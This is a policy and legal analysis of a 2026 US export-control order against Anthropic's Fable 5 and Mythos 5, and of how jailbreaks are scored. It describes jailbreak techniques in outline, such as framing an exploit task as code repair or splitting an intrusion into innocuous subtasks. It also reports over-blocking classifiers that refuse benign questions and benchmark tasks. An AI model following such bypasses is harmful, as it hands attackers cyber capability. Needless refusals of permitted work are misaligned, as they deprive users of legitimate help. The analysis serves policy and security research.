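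The order's breadth is hard to justify under this provision. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government's best answer is probably that a Chinese officer could use the model through a British company's account. This danger is real, since attackers do steal account keys and buy access from illegal resellers. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service that spies find useful.

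Anthropic was unlikely to get a licence by applying for one, because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. The company negotiated instead. In the 26 June letter that let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

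### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The regulations define an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology or source code, or when a foreign person receives either in speech or writing. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching these laws to cover the "mere usage" of a model.

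A customer in London who asks Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or source code. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 stating that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which are still on the BIS website. Many members of Congress seem to have understood the law the same way. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

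The government could reply that remote use lets foreigners copy a model indirectly. In a process called distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival gains some of the original's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this.

Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run but people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed export rule. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. If the possibility of laborious reverse engineering doesn't bring object code under the rule, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation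 should bring a chatbot under it. Distillation also takes so many questions that Anthropic could look for it in account activity without cutting off everyone else.

Under BIS's own guidance, answering a prompt is probably not an export of the model. The agency can change its interpretation, and officials writing in 2014 had no reason to consider a service that writes exploits on request. But companies had no warning of the change, because BIS made it in a private letter that took effect immediately.

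### Weights and answers

The deemed export rule fits access to a model's weights much better than it fits remote use. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the weights as the actual technology. If Anthropic gives a French engineer in San Francisco access to the weight files, she could run or copy the whole model. The government has treated weights as technology before, though a lawyer might argue that they resemble object code, which people can't read either.

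In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of some advanced models on the Commerce Control List. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it stifled innovation. The Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing the rule, but its text on model weights was still in the regulations in April 2026.

A control on weights alone would have affected foreign employees at Anthropic but not Fable 5's customers. Rozenshtein warns that those employees could include researchers needed to repair the safeguards that worried the government.

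The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might count as technology, and sending it would be a release. Rozenshtein finds this argument plausible, and it matches the danger officials had in mind.

However, it justifies a much smaller restriction than the one Lutnick imposed. Many of the models' answers, such as recipes, do not help anyone build a controlled item. Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify any controlled item that they would help someone develop or use. To defend a ban on all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed in June.

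### Foreign nationals and foreign persons

Anthropic told the public that the order covered "any foreign national", but Lutnick wrote "foreign person", according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. For individuals, "foreign person" is the narrower term in the regulations. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, a guide for its researchers, explains that the rule excludes permanent residents and certain people protected under immigration law, such as refugees. A Brazilian with a green card, for example, is a foreign national but not a foreign person. The term also covers companies incorporated abroad.

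A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. Ordinary controls treat countries differently, so this can decide whether a company needs a licence, but it made no difference to Lutnick's order.

The order also covered exports "to any destination worldwide", whatever the recipient's nationality. Its effect on a particular user depends on both phrases and on whether remote use is an export at all:

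| User | If remote use is an export | If remote use is not an export |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen visiting Japan | Anthropic needs a licence because the destination is abroad | No licence |
| Permanent resident in Ohio | No licence | No licence |
| Anthropic employee in San Francisco on a work visa | Anthropic needs a licence because this is a deemed export | No licence to use the model, but probably one to handle its weights |
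| British customer in London | Anthropic needs a licence | No licence, unless an answer contains controlled technology |

### Nationality as a test for cyber risk

The rule covers the Chinese military intelligence officers Lutnick named, because they are foreign persons, but it also covers billions of others, including the staff of allied governments who were testing and using the models for defence. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American ransomware gang could have kept using Fable 5 while a security engineer at a London hospital could not. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the restriction on foreigners inside the United States "just absurd", according to the law firm Steptoe.

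R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track a machine by its serial number, but an online service has no equivalent. A developer could create a rough one by checking users' identities. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the suspension to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With such checks, a future order might affect only foreigners, which would be less disruptive for Americans but would not stop a spy with a stolen account.

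Export law also does not restrict ordinary use by Americans at home. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), Americans need a licence for certain activities that support military intelligence in the listed countries. This could include running a model for a Chinese intelligence unit, but BIS could not use the rule to stop an American from hacking a bank in Chicago. It also could not use export controls to stop a developer's American staff from training or testing a model, so the law is little use against models that break into systems during those tests.

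The regulations do not cover published information or software, so BIS has the least control over a model once its weights are free for anyone to download.

### What a court could review

People who think a federal agency has acted unreasonably usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions and generally requires agencies to consult the public before making rules. Congress exempted export controls from both provisions, with narrow exceptions, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024).

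The export statute that preceded the 2018 Act had a similar exemption. In 1991 ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, wrote that the earlier exemption made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". It recommended repeal, arguing that Congress could protect foreign policy and national security by designing judicial review carefully. Congress nevertheless included the exemption in the 2018 Act.

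Courts can generally still hear claims that an agency exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. A judge might therefore rule on whether remote use is an export, but would be much less likely to decide whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious enough to justify the order.

Only one lawsuit against the order is publicly known. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. It asked the court to set the order aside, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers, including those under the Export Control Reform Act.

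In an argument related to free speech, Legion also claimed that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books and films. The economic emergency law that the government uses for sanctions does not allow controls on such materials. The classification is arguable, according to Harvard Law Review, but Lutnick relied on a different statute that has no such exemption.

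The export regulations exempt published software. According to the Review, this gives Anthropic a plausible defence because so many people could use Fable 5. That defence seems weaker than the argument about remote use, because Anthropic had opened a service to the public without publishing the software behind it, and had given Mythos 5 only to selected partners. A direct First Amendment claim would not depend on either exemption, but a court would first have to accept that the order restricted protected speech.

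The due process objection is that the government cut off access without a hearing. The Constitution usually entitles people to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something they have a right to. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claims a contractual right to use Fable 5, which is the kind of interest the objection depends on. Anthropic had an afternoon of phone calls before the order but, by its own account, saw no written evidence. The government could answer that courts let officials act first in an emergency and hear objections afterwards, and that it began talks with Anthropic the next day.

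No court is publicly known to have ruled on any of these arguments. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so a judge may decide that the case is moot. Anthropic had more at stake than Legion but chose to negotiate, and HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get faster results than litigation. Negotiating was probably sensible for Anthropic, which had its models back in under three weeks. But it meant that the company best placed to challenge the department's interpretation didn't do so, and officials can therefore rely on that interpretation again.

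### The case for and against this tool

The government's best argument for using export control law is speed. Both models were off about nine hours after officials first called Anthropic, while a new law or a public rulemaking would have taken months. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the reasoning that if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, officials should stop the deemed export first and judge the technical merits later. A mistaken suspension deprives customers of a model for a while, but if officials wait and the danger is real, a foreign intelligence service may keep the exploits it has already made.

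Congress had already created the export control power to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. The order also had some support outside the president's party; Steptoe notes that Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, agreed with the administration. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

But acting first is reasonable only if someone reviews the decision soon afterwards. Under Lutnick's order, only another letter from BIS could end the controls, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The government has not published the evaluation Kessler mentioned, and Anthropic had no right to an independent review of it.

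Critics also object that the department published no standard. Another developer could not learn from the letter what would get its model suspended. Anthropic claimed that other public models could find the same flaws, and Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. Congress's policy in the U.S. Code is that national security controls should be "tailored" to technologies that could pose a serious threat. A licence requirement for every foreign person and every use of two general-purpose models is hard to reconcile with that policy.

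Private letters also give officials influence over companies that never receive one. According to S&P Global, Kessler said companies now understand that BIS can restrict a model's distribution if its developer skips the voluntary testing process in the June executive order. This pressure may get dangerous models tested sooner, but it also makes the process less voluntary, and developers have to guess what would satisfy the officials running it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone.

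Mayer Brown suggests a more transparent way to use the same law. BIS has a temporary category on its control list, 0Y521, for items it has not yet permanently classified. It could use 0Y521 to publish the technical thresholds that make a model a concern and apply them to every developer. Anthropic's competitors would then know whether the thresholds covered their own models, and BIS could still act before it settled on a permanent rule. The Commerce Department would still need to explain why answering a prompt is an export.

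## When a jailbreak is serious enough to justify a suspension

Lutnick's June letter did not state how serious a jailbreak must be before the government may restrict a model. Anthropic and the officials spent an afternoon disputing whether Amazon's finding was minor, but they had no agreed way to measure its severity. Anthropic proposed a scale after the suspension, and an industry body published a similar one in November.

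### Why the existence of a jailbreak is a poor test

If one working jailbreak justified a suspension, governments would have to suspend every frontier model. UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. People can phrase the same request in endlessly many ways, so a fixed set of rules will always miss some. If the proof is right, no developer could meet the demand that officials reportedly made in June for guardrails that nobody can bypass.

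But the gaps are much harder to find in some models than in others, a difference the proof doesn't cover. The research nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against each of four leading models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity or chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI put the cost for those models above $14,200.

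### The safety margin and the grades of jailbreak

In a July post, Anthropic described the four categories into which Fable 5's classifiers sort security requests:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
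| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic's classifiers keep a safety margin by blocking requests that are probably harmless, meaning low-risk requests and some benign ones. This makes the model less useful, and not only for security work. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published by Understanding AI, describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release and getting an answer from a weaker model instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every task.

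A jailbreak's grade depends on how far past the margin it gets. A minor jailbreak unblocks something inside the margin, such as finding a flaw that a free scanner would also find. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour. The model might write exploits for one kind of flaw but still refuse to help the attacker hide or move through a network. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity because the attacker has to do the rest without the model. A universal jailbreak would unblock all these steps with the same method.

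Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. Checking that classification requires testing other models as well as reading Fable 5's answers, because a request to find a flaw is low-risk if other models can find the same flaw and high-risk if they can't.

### Anthropic's tests of the Amazon finding

Amazon's researchers reportedly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities and demonstrate one exploit by presenting a security exercise as ordinary code repair, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. Anthropic tested at least eight weaker models, and all of them reproduced the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among those that also identified the same vulnerabilities. Kimi K2.7 is an open model, so suspending Fable 5 could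 not have kept these particular results from an attacker.

The tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little new, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced something worse on other software. To find out, a tester would use it on many unfamiliar programs and count the flaws that only Fable 5 found. Anthropic says the technique exposed no cyber capability unique to its Mythos-class models, but it has published no such experiment. It also hasn't published how many attempts each model had or whether someone had already picked out the relevant code, as in AISLE's test of small models.

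Officials claimed that the bypass unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, which would make it far more serious, but they have published no evidence. Anthropic's comparison is therefore the best public evidence, and it supports a low severity grade. Techzine also considered the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted it knew very little about the specifics.

### How well the new classifier works

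Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Someone who can keep trying may still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might flag an account with dozens of blocked requests. Anthropic also says that the rare answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. More importantly, the 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

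Anthropic has not published how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the model's score on one benchmark was about 10 points lower than in June. This is thin evidence, but one would expect the score to fall when a weaker model answers some of the questions.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports a post on X in which Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". So the government has publicly confirmed its approval, but the comparison with other models, the 99% figure and CAISI's praise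 all depend on Anthropic's own account. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, it is harder to see why the government had to restrict the model before Anthropic replaced them.

### The four-part severity framework

In its July post, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

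- **Capability gain** is the cyber uplift that the jailbreak provides. It is highest if the jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts, and it falls if they have to sort good answers from bad ones.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
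- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

The grader adds the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The grader can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single exceptionally dangerous answer, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with others.

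Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released its own framework in November. Kumari's *Explained* lists nearly the same four factors. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum scores each factor from 0 to 3 and groups them into severity and likelihood. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the final rating. The Forum is taking comments on this first version until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. No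 government is publicly known to have adopted either framework.

### Scoring two cases

Suppose a researcher spends three weeks developing a universal jailbreak. The jailbroken model can find flaws, write exploits and, in separate tasks, produce malware, all nearly as well as it could without safeguards. Users need some experience to adapt the jailbreak to each task. The researcher has told only the developer about it. The table scores this case on the Forum's 0–3 scale, alongside Amazon's finding as each side described it. The scores are illustrative, not official.

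| Factor | Amazon's finding, on Anthropic's evidence | Amazon's finding, on officials' claims | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 5, but the zero gain keeps the rating at the bottom | 10 | 8 |

Amazon's finding falls at opposite ends of the scale depending on whose account is used, almost entirely because the two sides disagree about what the jailbreak unlocked. No formula can settle that disagreement unless someone tests the technique. If the officials were right, Amazon's finding was even more urgent than the hypothetical universal jailbreak, because it was easier to discover.

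The smaller scores are debatable too. Amazon needed at most two days to find its technique, which suggests that others could find it, but its researchers are experts. Finding several flaws could count as one task or as many. If the invented jailbreak leaked, its discoverability would rise from 0 to 3 and its total from 8 to 11, although the model would be no more capable. The leak is still a good reason to treat the two situations differently, because a developer can usually repair a confidential jailbreak while the model stays available, but people may use a public one before the repair is ready.

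Choosing the factors also takes judgement. An older formula, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, bases 30% of the score on how many subjects a jailbreak works on, 30% on the quality of the answers, and 40% on how many companies and models it affects. It gives no weight to what an attacker could get elsewhere, so a jailbreak that produced only information available in a library could score highly. This makes it less useful than Anthropic's formula for deciding whether a suspension would deprive attackers of anything, though it is better for measuring how widely safeguards fail.

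### What the scores can miss

Several low-scoring jailbreaks can add up to a serious attack. One might help an attacker map a network, another write an exploit for a common flaw, and a third hide the intrusion. Anthropic's draft lets graders raise the level of jailbreaks that work together, but the graders have to know about all of them. An attacker may combine one jailbreak of Claude with one of Gemini, and neither developer would see the whole attack. Attackers also don't always need a jailbreak that looks dangerous. The Chinese group that used Claude Code in 2025 divided its intrusions into small tasks that each seemed legitimate on their own.

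The moving baseline can also discourage repairs. Once one model leaks an ability, the same leak from a rival offers attackers little gain and scores close to zero. This makes sense for deciding whether to suspend the rival, since attackers would just use the first model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues for this reason that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models within reach. But if every developer can excuse its own leak by pointing to someone else's, nobody has a reason to repair the first one. A low score is therefore a reason not to suspend a model, but the developer should still repair the jailbreak.

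Security teams already know these problems from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and inspired Anthropic's proposal. Vendors and customers have used it as a common language for nearly two decades. But a CVSS base score describes how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer is online. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Other systems now fill some of the gaps. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. CISA has replaced CVSS scores with a decision method that accounts for more of the circumstances when it sets repair deadlines for federal agencies.

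The jailbreak frameworks improve on a CVSS score alone by including how easily attackers can find and use a technique, but they still leave out much of the context in which a model is used. Resilient Cyber says, for example, that the same jailbreak does far more damage in an AI agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. According to Kumari, Microsoft also thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique.

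Jailbreaks also differ from the software flaws that CVSS scores in how fixes reach users, and this weakens the case for suspension. A software company can publish a fix, but every customer has to install it, which may take months. The developer of a hosted model can change its classifiers for everyone at once. Whoever decides on a suspension therefore needs to weigh the severity score against the time a fix would take. A day of exposure to a serious jailbreak may be acceptable if it is confidential, but a month of exposure to a public one would be hard to defend.

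### Evidence that only officials hold

Officials may know things that would change a score, and a framework that relied only on published evidence would leave them out. An intelligence agency might learn that a hostile state already has the technique, which would raise the technique's discoverability score to the maximum even if the developer thought it was secret. The agency might also have used the technique against classified systems and seen results that no public test could show.

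But secret evidence makes errors harder to find. Anthropic says officials only described their evidence to it on 12 June. If they had shown the company the exact prompts and outputs, its engineers could have run the prompts on other models that afternoon. Officials can often protect an intelligence source and still share the technique, which the developer needs to fix the flaw. If they can't share the technique with the company, they could at least let independent experts with security clearance check whether other models produce the same results.

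According to Semafor's *View*, the White House discussed a framework for judging the cyber risks of frontier models with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details either. The columnist defends this partly because knowledge of new offensive capabilities is strategically valuable, and partly because the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. These are good reasons to keep particular tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but much weaker reasons to hide the level of severity at which the government would act.

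### Whether a company should grade its own failures

Anthropic knows its safeguards better than anyone else, but it had a lot to gain from classing Amazon's finding as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have a general incentive to understate severity, because they like to boast that their models withstand outside testing. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and says these developers listen to its findings but contest their severity and set their own timetables for repairs.

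People can disagree about whether something counts as a jailbreak at all. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards with prompts alone, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek.

Some developers barely respond to jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but researchers in those programmes must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing such an agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

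Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to count the decision in published statistics. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade jailbreaks itself and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave model the clearinghouse on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

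The appeals process seems the most useful first step, because it keeps the developer's knowledge while discouraging self-serving grades. The Frontier Model Forum's framework should make grades easier to compare, but the Forum's members are the companies whose models would be graded. Resilient Cyber favors giving the work to a wider body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks, which already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author helped found that scoring project, so he also has a stake in who does the grading.

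### Jailbreaks reported since July

The clearest comparison with Fable 5 is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model seemed to perform as well on public hacking benchmarks as it did without a jailbreak. Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, judged the jailbreaks at least as severe as the one that led to the order against Fable 5.

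OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and adjusted its safeguards to stop them. It also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. UK AISI still found one in every round, so the fixes probably blocked particular attacks without removing the underlying weakness. FAR.AI's later failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict this, because FAR.AI used a basic set of published techniques, and a model can withstand those and still be vulnerable to a skilled team.

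At the US government's request, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6, limiting it to a small group of trusted partners from 26 June. But the model was on the market by late July, and no export order against it is publicly known. The same is true of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks in the first and 249 in the second across all the fields it tested. GPT-5.5 was not put under an order in the spring either. The Decoder reported that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours and then could not verify OpenAI's final fix because of a configuration problem.

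Timing may explain part of the difference. UK AISI reported its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before the launch, when OpenAI could still work on them without withdrawing the model from users, while Amazon found its technique after Fable 5's public release. A difference in capability is a less convincing explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 both nearly completed the same 32-step simulated attack. On the published evidence about the jailbreaks, officials had a stronger case for holding back GPT-5.6 than for withdrawing Fable 5.

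## Delays and restrictions that developers impose on themselves

Apart from the June order and the staggered launch of GPT-5.6, which the US government had requested, developers themselves chose nearly all the publicly known suspensions of 2026. Some kept hacking skills away from attackers. Others stopped models that had broken into outside systems, or gave a company time to protect its model weights from theft. The company that stopped the work usually also decided when to resume it.

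### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of a "large increase in capabilities" over its predecessors, as the company wrote in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks. Another reason was that Anthropic had no safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous answers. It planned to test new safeguards on an upcoming Claude Opus model, which posed less risk, and to release models like Mythos Preview once the safeguards worked. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not among the partners given access, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

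About 50 organisations could use the model from the start through Project Glasswing. They mainly searched their own software for flaws. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join.

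Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of this class, to the public on 9 June. Eighteen days earlier, it had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. Anthropic may have finished the new safeguards in the meantime, and outside testers tried to break them before the launch. But Anthropic itself set the condition for release and decided that it had met that condition.

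Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic therefore began holding the model back about two months before the public announcement.

Anthropic has never opened the less restricted Mythos models to everyone. Since 6 October, it has offered them through three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, as CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes:

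- The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
- The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems or a client's, and only organisations can apply.
- The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that may test power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic vets its members together with the US government, and moved the existing Glasswing partners into it.

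### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The figure of less than 1% fixed by September comes from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. It covers the flaws that Anthropic found by scanning open-source software, which anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic publishes a ledger of individual findings and a dashboard of totals, and the two give different numbers of repairs:

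| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic's report. By that count, maintainers had fixed 1.6% of the findings by September instead of 0.8%. The choice of count affects the trend more. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while the dashboard gained 208.

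Both percentages make maintainers look slower than they were, because Anthropic had not yet told them about roughly nine-tenths of the findings. In September the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and 2,096 that maintainers had been told about but not fixed, so they had repaired about 9% of these flaws. Most of the backlog was still waiting for Anthropic's staff or the outside security firms it uses to check whether the flaws were real.

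Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings by 22 May and confirmed 90.8% of them. The firms probably did not review a random sample, so the other 21,000 may contain a higher share of false alarms. The model tended to exaggerate severity. Among the flaws that had received public identification numbers, it rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating after review. One of the others, in a program called Temporal Server, can be exploited only by an attacker who already has a privileged internal password or key. The program's maintainers scored its severity at 2.3 out of 10.

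Mistakes like these use up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads work on curl, a widely used data transfer tool, spent hours checking five "confirmed" Mythos findings and concluded that only one was a vulnerability, and a minor one, according to Cornelißen. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Others prefer to see everything, and Anthropic sent them nearly 5,000 unchecked reports at their request.

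None of these figures includes flaws that partners found and repaired in their own products. In a survey, a limited number of partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA. That figure is self-reported and counts vulnerabilities found, whether or not they were repaired. But a company that finds a flaw in its own code can assign an engineer to it the same day. Business customers of another Anthropic tool, which uses a weaker model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

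The months of restricted access probably helped large software companies much more than open-source volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Fable 5 came out less than three weeks later, when many of the remaining flaws were still within the 90 days that researchers conventionally allow for repairs. The release relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep attackers from using the model to find the same flaws.

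VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells vulnerability data, which may explain why its criticism is so sharp. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier also found the lack of repairs suspicious and objected that Anthropic asks people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but it could still publish one consistent count of repairs and ask its partners how many of their 129,000 flaws they have fixed.

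### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI first restricted GPT-6 Astra inside the company, before any customer had the model. On 7 August, according to Reuters, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking, and only a small group of testers received the full cyber functions. OpenAI plans to widen that group through a programme called Daybreak. The first release came 27 days after the work stoppage, and OpenAI had not announced when the restriction on cyber functions would end.

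Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview entirely, whereas OpenAI withheld only one kind of help. OpenAI's method restricts customers much less, because they can still use the best model to check a proof or write a report. But it depends entirely on safeguards that recognise dangerous requests, and UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6. Anthropic also relied on such safeguards when it released Fable 5, so the companies differed mostly in how long they waited.

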